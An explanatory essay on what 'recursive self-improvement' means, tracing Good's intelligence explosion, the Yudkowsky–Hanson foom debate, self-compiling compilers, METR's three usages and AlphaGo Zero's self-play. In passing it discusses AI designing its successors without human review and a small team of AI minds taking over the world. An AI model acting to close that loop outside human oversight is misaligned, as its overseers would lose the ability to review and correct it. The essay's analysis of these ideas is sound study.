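# Where recursive self-improvement ends and ordinary AI-assisted progress begins

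## What does "recursive self-improvement" mean, and why do people disagree about it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI in a way that also improves the ability to make further improvements. An AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is also better at AI research and helps build the next one. Nearly everyone who uses the term would accept this basic definition, but they disagree about whether AI has to do all of the work or just some of it, and about whether progress has to speed up and by how much. On the loosest reading, RSI has been happening for years, while on the strictest, nobody has achieved it. In ordinary AI-assisted progress, by contrast, people do the research and use AI systems as tools.

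### How a model gets made, and where a loop can form

A modern AI model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, is a very large collection of numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the model does well at predicting text, solving problems or whatever else its makers score. Building a new model takes algorithms (the design of the network and the recipe for training it), training data, computing power, and human research to work out what to do with the other three. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the human work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea.

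AI can help with any of this. A model can write training code, produce practice problems for another model, find a quicker way to run the same calculation on the same chips, or suggest an experiment. If that help goes into the model's own successor, there is a feedback loop: what the system puts out today becomes an input to the same system later. (The words "same system" need some stretching here, since the successor is a different model. Part of the dispute about RSI is about how far they stretch.)

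In a December 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year to illustrate the effect of a feedback loop. An owner who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years. If the bond cost $100 and the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total interest is about $1,645. The spender's total takings $y$ grow at a fixed rate, $dy/dt = c$, which gives a straight line. The reinvestor's holdings $y$ grow in proportion to their size, $dy/dt = ry$, which gives an exponential curve. Yudkowsky doubted that solving equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI. They only show why a future with a feedback loop might not continue the trends of a past without one.

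The same post uses an example to separate getting better at a task from getting better at making improvements. If a capable AI writes a good chess program, the AI itself is no different afterwards. But if it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next job with a better memory. That changes the improver, meaning whatever makes the improvements, which could be a program, a model, a research team, or people and models together.

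In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) defines a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better". He excludes genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions against a fixed measure of success. They find better solutions, but their search procedure seldom becomes fundamentally more capable, and improvements become rarer and smaller after the easy gains. He also excludes a system that only buys more memory of a kind it already has. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind.

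That last exclusion is harder to defend than it looks, because a laboratory with twice as many chips can run more experiments, and more experiments can speed up improvement even if nobody has invented a new chip. So people can disagree about what to count even when they define recursive self-improvement simply as getting "better at getting better".

### From Good's machine to "seed AI"

The underlying argument goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably better machines than itself. Good concluded, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in full, that an "intelligence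 explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase now means rapid, runaway growth in AI capability driven by AI improving AI.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply that each machine can design a better one but not how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to produce the next. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated such a premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's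 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, likewise identifies the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. These returns correspond to the interest rate on the bond, but nobody is sure how large they are.

Good also assumed that people would stop designing the machines: "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines." His scenario doesn't include AI that only partly helps human designers, because it starts with a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual task.

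The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. The earliest use listed in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of the main definitions by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), is in a 2007 book chapter by Yudkowsky. The chapter describes a "seed AI", which is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Good thought the process would have to start with a superhuman machine, whereas a seed AI could start out less capable and improve from there. Even so, Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement to appear only once the seed AI had considerable general intelligence and a good understanding of its own workings.

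By the 2008 post, Yudkowsky was defending a deliberately narrow sense of the term, which applied to an AI rewriting its own source code "and not to humans inventing farming". In this account, natural selection shaped the human brain, brains came up with methods such as science, science produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to build bridges and computers. Improvements in methods and knowledge have fed back into one another for centuries, because better methods bring more knowledge, which supports more inventors. But the brain has stayed roughly as it was. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms could use its knowledge to improve how it thinks, and so discover more, which Yudkowsky regarded as a new kind of loop.

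Several readers of Overcoming Bias were unconvinced. One pointed out that computers already helped to design the next generation of computers and did more of the work each time. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it depends on which abstractions one emphasises, since almost any new thing can be described as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar. Yudkowsky answered that people have to admit that farming and self-rewriting are different things before they can argue about whether they behave alike. That seems right, and it is a reason to have two terms, but it doesn't settle which of the two should be called "recursive self-improvement".

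The narrow sense has another difficulty, which has grown with time. Most of what a present-day model can do comes from numbers set during training, which it can't read and edit line by line like a program. The nearest equivalent of rewriting its own mind is to train a new model. Yampolskiy anticipated the problem that if a system replaces most of its code with each generation, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and suggested thinking of the system as building a different system that pursues the same goals better.

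If building a successor counts as self-improvement, it is harder to exclude cases where people help with the building. Yampolskiy is inconsistent on this point, in a paragraph that already contains much of the present argument. He writes that when human scientists develop AI with ever better software tools, "we can't really talk about self-improvement" because the scientists themselves stay the same, but he also classifies this as an "indirect" type of RSI.

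### Three current meanings

Cunningham's survey of definitions, published in June 2026, covers 28 publications from Good to that month and charts which terms each one coined and which it borrowed. Most of the terms appeared only once. Only a few, including "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", came into common use.

Writers who use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" don't all mean the same thing by it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a process in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself, and which might continue long enough to end in an intelligence explosion. In a 2026 paper, the researcher Tom Davidson and three economists treat it as a matter of degree, with AI systems becoming "increasingly capable" of designing and improving themselves. Favaro and Clark use it for an end point, an AI that can design and develop its own successor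 fully autonomously. A laboratory could therefore be well advanced in recursive self-improvement by Davidson's definition without having started by Favaro and Clark's.

Technical researchers have the same trouble. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together fundamentally different ambitions. Some of the systems revise their own answers, others adapt the software around the model or train on data they have generated, and a growing number do AI research. Only some of these activities make a system better at making further improvements.

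In a July 2026 research note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) into three groups (METR, 2026). They wrote that everyone agrees RSI means that what models can do feeds back into how models improve, but that the groups differ in what else they require. The views in the note are theirs and not necessarily METR's.

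Some people count any feedback from AI into AI development as recursive self-improvement. METR lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) defines it similarly, as "when AI systems help train their successors".

Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks, say from twelve months to six and then to three, instead of staying fixed. If it kept halving like that, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, and a few economic models do define a "singularity" as infinite output in finite time. METR's example of this usage is Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In his post *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert sets three conditions for RSI: the loop must be closed, it must amplify itself so that the next models bring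 bigger improvements than the current ones, and it must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert thinks friction will outweigh this amplification, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In the post's subtitle, he accepts that "self-improvement is real" but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

The remaining group reserves the term for full autonomy, and here METR cites Favaro and Clark.

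People can agree that AI helps to build AI and still disagree about nearly everything that follows from it, because weak and strong feedback lead to very different results. Let $k$ be the amount of improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. With $k = 0.5$, one unit produces half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the first unit, never exceeds two. With $k = 1.2$, one unit produces 1.2, then 1.44, and the tenth round alone produces more than six. Willison's definition is met whenever $k$ is above zero, while Lambert's requirement of ever bigger improvements is met only when $k$ is above one. If the rounds are equally long and a unit is a doubling of capability, $k$ above one means more doublings in each round than in the last, which is faster-than-exponential growth.

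METR's grouping is useful but a bit too tidy, because people's definitions tend to combine several criteria. METR puts Lambert under growth, for example, but Lambert's first condition is about whether the loop is closed.

### Three criteria, and why they come apart

Three demands come up again and again in these definitions, and each disputed case can be tested against them:

1. A closed loop: the system proposes, tests and adopts its own improvements without a person reviewing them.
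2. No need for humans: the work would carry on if all the people left. (The researcher Ajeya Cotra has finer gradations, from machines that barely limp along alone to machines that do better without people.)
3. Compounding gains: the gains of one round make the gains of later rounds larger or faster.

A loop can be closed and still need humans. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Nobody has to approve each rewrite, so the loop is closed within the exercise. But the exercise depends on people, who supplied the code, chose the goal and set the correctness checks. The gains also don't compound in the relevant sense, because the Claude that makes the last rewrite is the same model that made the first.

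The opposite case would be a laboratory whose AI could do all of the research alone, but whose managers still approve every change, for safety or because the law requires it. The laboratory wouldn't need humans to keep progress going, but its loop would still be open because each change would need human approval.

Whether gains compound is also separate from whether people are involved. The interest on the bond compounds even if its owner reads every statement and fills in every reinvestment form by hand. Similarly, each model could speed up work on the next by more than the last one did, even in a laboratory where people check every step. And a machine that works entirely alone can have gains that shrink, like the line of successors that never gets more than 21 per cent ahead. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that feeding a process back into itself can produce very fast progress or "nearly zero progress".

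People probably treated the three as one thing because they arrive together in Good's story. A machine that surpasses everybody at everything needs no human colleagues or reviewers, and Good took it as obvious that the gains would grow. As long as RSI was a thought experiment, nobody had to say which of these features made it RSI. Some of them have since appeared early and in part, and people now define RSI by the feature that matters most for their own purposes. METR's researchers want to forecast capabilities, so they care about the strength of the feedback. Favaro and Clark worry, among other things, about people losing control of AI systems, and for that worry it matters a great deal whether people are still needed for the work or still reviewing it.

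### One fact, three answers

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Is that recursive self-improvement?

If any feedback from one model into the next counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI), then it is already happening, because Claude's output goes into the making of the next Claude. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes roughly this view in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next, so a kind of RSI has been going on for a while.

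If recursive self-improvement requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, the share of code written by AI can't show whether it is happening, because that share can't rise above 100 per cent. A laboratory could go from no AI-written code to only AI-written code, get one large increase in speed, and then continue at the new pace without accelerating further. It would be evidence if each model sped up the work on its successor by more than the previous model did. Anthropic reports that its engineers' output has climbed steeply, but also that human review of the new code has become a bottleneck, which is the kind of friction Lambert has in mind.

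If RSI means full autonomy, it has not happened. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark write. People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given more than one of these answers. *When AI builds itself*, which carries Clark's name, gives the strict definition. *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue from the same month, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of RSI from a "prosaic" one. Maximalist RSI is an AI smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and Clark puts the chance of that by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Prosaic RSI is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Clark thinks the evidence supports the idea that this has started at Anthropic, but says none of it is conclusive. The main evidence is the growing volume of merged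 code, which is decent evidence of a speedup but weaker evidence that the speedup is compounding, as the definition requires.

Readers could easily confuse two senses of "recursive self-improvement" because both were linked to Anthropic. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and described this as "a process known as recursive self-improvement". A month later, Anthropic's own essay reserved the term for something that had not happened. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after this essay.

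Despite its title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and others, does not use RSI as a technical term. As METR explains, it instead examines how strong the feedback is, and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The paper describes the effect of a more capable model on the rate of algorithmic progress as the hardest quantity to estimate.

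## Does a compiler that compiles itself count?

Software has been able to improve itself in a limited way since the early 1960s. A compiler is a program that translates code written in a language such as C into the numerical instructions that a chip carries out. An optimising compiler also tries to make the translated program run faster. For example, if a program multiplies the same two numbers on each of a million passes through a loop, the compiler can move the multiplication out of the loop so that the chip does it only once. Because a compiler is itself a program, people can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler, then repeat the process with the faster one.

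Hardly anyone would call a compiler AI, so strictly speaking, a compiler that compiles itself falls outside the definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). But the process is a similar loop, and it is simple enough to follow to the point where it stops.

### How a compiler builds itself

A compiler is "self-hosting" if it is written in the language it translates, like a C compiler written in C. If no C compiler exists yet, the first build needs some other tool. In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and first ran it with an interpreter, a slower kind of program that carries out code directly without translating it first.

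Later versions are easier to build, since the old compiler can compile the new one. GCC, a widely used free compiler, does this in three stages. Suppose its developers have just added a new optimisation to the source code.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result can apply the new optimisation to other programs, but its own machine code doesn't benefit from it, because the old compiler produced that code.
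2. The stage 1 compiler translates the same source code. The result applies the new optimisation and also benefits from it, so it runs faster.
3. The stage 2 compiler translates the same source code once more.

Stage 3 is bit-for-bit identical to stage 2. The compilers from stages 1 and 2 run at different speeds, but they apply the same translation rules, so they turn the same source code into the same machine code. GCC's build process compares stages 2 and 3, and if they differ, there is a bug somewhere.

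### Why it stops

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a runaway they called "foom". In one post, Yudkowsky used the optimising compiler as an example of self-improvement that does not lead to further improvement.

An optimising compiler must make a program run faster without changing its output for any input. This still applies when the program is the compiler itself. A better method of optimising would change the compiler's output, because it would turn the same source code into different machine code, so the compiler can't introduce one by compiling itself. It can only produce a faster copy of itself that uses the same method. Yudkowsky concluded that the improvements a compiler makes to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

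He then pointed out an exception. A compiler might have too many possible optimisations to try in the time allowed, so it uses whatever it has found when time runs out. A faster version of this compiler gets through more of them, finds some that the original missed, and so produces a different compiler when it compiles itself again.

Suppose the original compiler finds enough optimizations to make itself 20 per cent faster, and that 20 per cent more searching finds 20 per cent more speedup, which Yudkowsky admits is unrealistic. The new compiler can do 1.2 times as much searching in the same time, so it finds a speedup of 20 × 1.2 = 24 per cent. The next finds 20 × 1.24 = 24.8 per cent, and the one after that 24.96 per cent. Each speedup is measured against the original compiler, so successive rounds add 20 percentage points, then 4, then 0.8, then 0.16. The total approaches 25 per cent but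 never passes it.

The same sum works for any gain per round $k$. Let $g_n$ be the total gain after $n$ rounds, as a fraction of the original speed. The first round gives $g_1 = k$, and each later round gives $g_{n+1} = k(1 + g_n)$, so

$$g_n = k + k^2 + \dots + k^n.$$

Multiplying by $k$ and subtracting leaves $g_n - k g_n = k - k^{n+1}$, which means that

$$g_n = \frac{k(1 - k^n)}{1 - k}.$$

When $k$ is below one, $k^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total gain approaches $k/(1-k)$. For the compiler, that is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. With $k = 0.9$ it would end up ten times as fast as it began, and with $k = 0.99$ a hundred times as fast.

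At $k = 1$ the formula would divide by zero, but the sum itself is easy: it is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Each round adds as much speed as the original compiler had, for ever. Above one, each round adds more than the last and growth is exponential. (A unit of improvement here is a fixed amount of speed, not a doubling as in the earlier discussion of Lambert's definition.)

Yudkowsky took the letter $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, $k$ was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. If $k$ had been 0.9994, each fission would have led to about 1,666 more in total before the chain died out. A very small difference in $k$ can therefore matter enormously, but only when $k$ is near one, and a compiler's $k$ of 0.2 is far below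 that.

Software is also less regular than uranium. As Yudkowsky noted, nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round needs a new one. The easy optimisations would run out and $k$ would fall, so even the 25 per cent is generous. Some real compilers record how a program behaves while it runs and use the record to optimise it better next time. People also use this technique on compilers themselves, with useful but modest speedups.

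### Tools that help to build better tools

In practice, programmers use compilers to write better compilers, and engineers use computers to design better computers. If we count the people and their tools as one system, that system has been improving itself for decades, and the improvement doesn't stop after one round.

Hanson began the 2008 debate with loops of this kind. In the opening posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he says that one tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other, and that chains of aid can form a circle. He then imagines a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

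The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving the computers. He called this "getting better at getting better", and Yampolskiy later defined RSI in almost the same words. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 they showed the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

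Hanson pointed out that the tools didn't make the team that built them radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to take over the world by improving themselves if they wouldn't expect UberTool to do so.

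Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that cutting and pasting text beats using a typewriter, but argued that most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor doesn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent dealing with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by half a per cent. Both effects push $k$ far below one.

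These figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound and applies to compilers. If a tenth of the work of improving a compiler is waiting for it to finish, even an instantaneous compiler would speed up the work by only about 11 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that anything like a runaway requires as many as possible of the processes that drive improvement to be inside the loop. Engelbart's mouse, for example, did not make him more intelligent, so his intelligence remained outside the loop.

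### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating tools. He questioned whether an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary office work was irrelevant, because the only improvements that count are those that go into making further improvements. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

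Hanson also objected to how Yudkowsky used the word "recursive". He argued that many important innovations have expanded what people can deliberately change, and that each expansion makes it easier to improve everything else. "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" he asked.

Yudkowsky gave part of the answer ten days later, in a post aimed at a commenter called Tim Tyler, who kept saying that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. As a test, Yudkowsky proposed giving engineers at the chip maker Intel either nothing but computers from 1998 or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and seeing how much the pace changed. He guessed that the feedback was real but weak, with a doubling taking about nineteen months with the old machines and seventeen with the future ones, instead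 of the usual eighteen.

The guess about the old machines looks low to me, because by 2008 a processor had hundreds of millions of transistors, and engineers needed software to lay them out and check them.

Yudkowsky said he would accept correction from anyone who worked at Intel. Whatever the right numbers are, the test is good because it measures how strong a loop is, not just whether one exists.

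For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined engineers whose minds run as software on the chips they design. Each time the chips double in speed, the engineers think twice as fast, so the time to the next doubling falls from eighteen months to nine, then to four and a half. He didn't think this would happen, and physical limits would stop it anyway, but the example shows why "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers".

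Hanson wasn't satisfied, and wrote that if "recursive" means that growth accelerates, it is an open question whether any particular case is recursive, while if it means a loop of things that help one another grow, plenty of cases are recursive but their growth may or may not accelerate. Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and said that recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, one with strong feedback and one without. Hanson asked where the line fell between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one, and their published version of the exchange ends there.

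Hanson was right about this. The Intel test gives a number, but that number doesn't show where RSI begins. One option is to draw no line. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term RSI "very inclusively". The term covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. An AI that improved itself by 20 per cent, then 4, then 0.8 would count as RSI, though not as a very interesting example.

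### "Business as usual"

Karpathy goes further and counts compilers as part of recursive self-improvement. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but that it would be "business as usual", because the explosion had been under way for decades. "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," he said. Compilers were an early way of automating software, and he saw them as part of the same smooth speedup as Google Search, code editors, autocomplete and coding agents such as Claude Code, which all help engineers build the next round of models.

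Karpathy looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic output figures and couldn't find either. He argued that new technologies spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same growth of about 2 per cent a year. If none of the earlier tools produced a visible jump, anyone who expects AI to produce one has to explain what makes it different.

Patel explained that a true replacement for a human worker is "labor itself" rather than another productivity tool. He argued that companies are short of talented people, and that billions of extra minds could start firms and invent things without waiting for anyone to work out how to use them. Karpathy replied that "computing was labor" too. This is literally true of compilers, which do a job programmers once did by hand.

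But a compiler took over one part of the job and left the rest to people. Patel had said earlier in the interview that if machines do 99 per cent of a job, the last 1 per cent delays everything else. If machines do a share $p$ of some work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes at most $1/(1-p)$ times as fast. That is ten times for 90 per cent and a hundred times for 99 per cent, and the limit disappears only at 100 per cent. In every case in Karpathy's history, people still did part of the work, so it is good evidence about the next such case but weaker evidence about the one Patel had in mind, where machines do all of it.

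The growth figures also support Karpathy's case less than they seem to. When Patel asked whether AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, Karpathy agreed but then said that the growth rate had stayed roughly constant. Patel replied that this holds only for the last two or three centuries, and that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from about 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent, which cut an economy's doubling time from roughly 350 years to 35. Karpathy was suspicious of the older records but said he was willing to be convinced either way.

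Yudkowsky encountered a version of the "already exploding" argument in 2008. He agreed that humanity was in a runaway compared with the rest of the biosphere, but suggested reserving that word for things that move very fast relative to us, since using one name for both tempts people to think the difference doesn't matter.

### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, agrees with Karpathy that self-improvement is not new, and uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* describes civilisation as already self-improving. According to the essay's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep such systems to linear growth or an S-shaped curve that levels off. Science is Chollet's main example.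 Scientists produce knowledge and instruments that help other scientists, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear, even though far more people and money now go into research.

Chollet's explanation, in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, is that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky said something very similar about Engelbart, and both think the gains from better tools are limited by whatever the tools don't improve. They disagree about whether an AI could ever bring enough of the other parts into the self-improvement loop. Chollet thinks it couldn't, because much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in culture and surroundings. He points to children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language.

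Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that children have always grown up among other people, so there was no evolutionary pressure to build in what their surroundings would reliably supply. Their need for those surroundings doesn't show how much information the surroundings contain, or whether a designed mind would need them too. He also cites Go, where human skill rests on centuries of recorded games and teaching. The program AlphaGo Zero used neither, and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

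Chollet also argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. This matters for tools as well as minds, because an improvement that helps with only one kind of problem is unlikely to help find the next improvement. But as MIRI's reply explains, the average includes worlds with no patterns at all. One simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. After four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is one in six. The rule does well on coins with almost any bias and loses little on a fair one. It is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, and a person, who would also notice heads and tails alternating, is more general still.

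This deals with the theorem, but not with the bottlenecks. Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games, but a scientist often has to wait for an experiment. For science, Yudkowsky's 2008 point about unchanging brains is the better argument, because it makes the record of science a poor guide to a system in which every important part of the improver changes. That leaves open whether any real AI laboratory could be such a system, and Yudkowsky says his reply tests Chollet's arguments and doesn't try to prove that an explosion will happen.

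### How the compiler does on the three criteria

A self-hosting compiler has a closed loop, but only the first pass through it is useful. Nobody reviews the changes it makes to its own machine code during a build. The automatic check at the end only shows that stages 2 and 3 match, so people have to time the new compiler to find out whether it is better than the old one.

A compiler that compiles itself fails the test of not needing humans. If its developers left, it could keep compiling itself forever, but it would produce the same file every time. New optimisations have to come from a person, who may now be working with an AI model.

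Its gains don't compound either. An ordinary compiler gets one speedup from compiling itself, and doing it again adds no more. With Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler, each gain leads to another, but each is only a fifth the size of the one before.

So a compiler on its own isn't recursively self-improving, even in the basic sense of getting better at making improvements. Karpathy's claim is more defensible if the improver is the whole industry of programmers, chips and software, which has become better at improving computers. But then people do much of the work and the compiler is one of their tools, which is also how ordinary AI-assisted progress works. Willison's definition is almost as broad as Karpathy's, and it excludes compilers only because it requires that the system helping to train its successor be an AI.

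## Does a model that learns from its own games or its own output count?

A compiler gains from compiling itself only once, because its method of optimising never changes. Some AI systems also have a fixed learning method but improve over many rounds, because each round's system produces the data the next one learns from. In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In a synthetic-data loop, a language model trains on text that a model wrote, often an earlier version of itself.

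Some of these loops run for days without anyone intervening between rounds. Whether they are recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on which part of the system counts as the improver and whether that part gets better.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe giving it the rules and a neural network full of random numbers, so that it began by playing at random.

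For any position, the network outputs probabilities $p$ for the possible moves and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The loop runs as follows.

1. To choose a move, the program looks ahead. It tries out 1,600 lines of play in about 0.4 seconds, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves it has hardly tried. At the end of each line the network estimates who is winning, and that estimate raises or lowers the average for every move on the way there. The moves that the search visited most often get the highest probabilities, $\pi$.
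2. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules decide the result, $z$, which is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$.
4. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over and generates the next games, 25,000 at a time.

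In step 3, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network predicts the winner less accurately, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ more from those of the search. The last term discourages very large values in the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

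The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. After 40 days of training, its Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Training makes the network more likely to choose the search's moves without searching, so the next search starts from better first guesses and finds even better moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each iteration improves the program "by a small amount" and raises the quality of the games it learns from.

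After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, or nearly 200 batches of 25,000. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against top professionals.

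For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

### What improved and what stayed fixed

The player improved greatly, but the learning algorithm, the network's design, the length of the search and the rules that decided who won stayed the same throughout training, and people had chosen all of them.

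Some of those choices greatly improved play. When the researchers trained old and new network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The loop couldn't have made either improvement, because it could change only the weights.

The search settings are a partial exception. DeepMind tuned them with an automatic optimiser that used a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run with the network from the 3-day run. DeepMind therefore used one run's network to configure the next run's search, but this happened between runs, because people decided to do it.

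The network guides the search that produces its training targets, so as it plays better, those targets improve too. The process that improves the player therefore also got better, but it didn't get faster. The first run took 36 hours to go from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, while the larger network took 40 days to finish about 1,450 points above that. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in other ways, but this looks like a loop with a gain per round below one, where each improvement leads to a smaller one. Improvement at Go is also limited by perfect play.

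### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

AlphaGo Zero restarted the argument that Yudkowsky and Hanson had begun in 2008. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side. Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic architecture would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory built it.

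Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs took only about two years to go from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach. He admitted to losing money by betting against progress that fast. He attributed the progress to a better and simpler architecture rather than self-improvement, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

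Hanson replied that the dispute had been about the broader question of whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, he argued, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero would be the last one needed. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be, and he granted that neither view was easy to refute.

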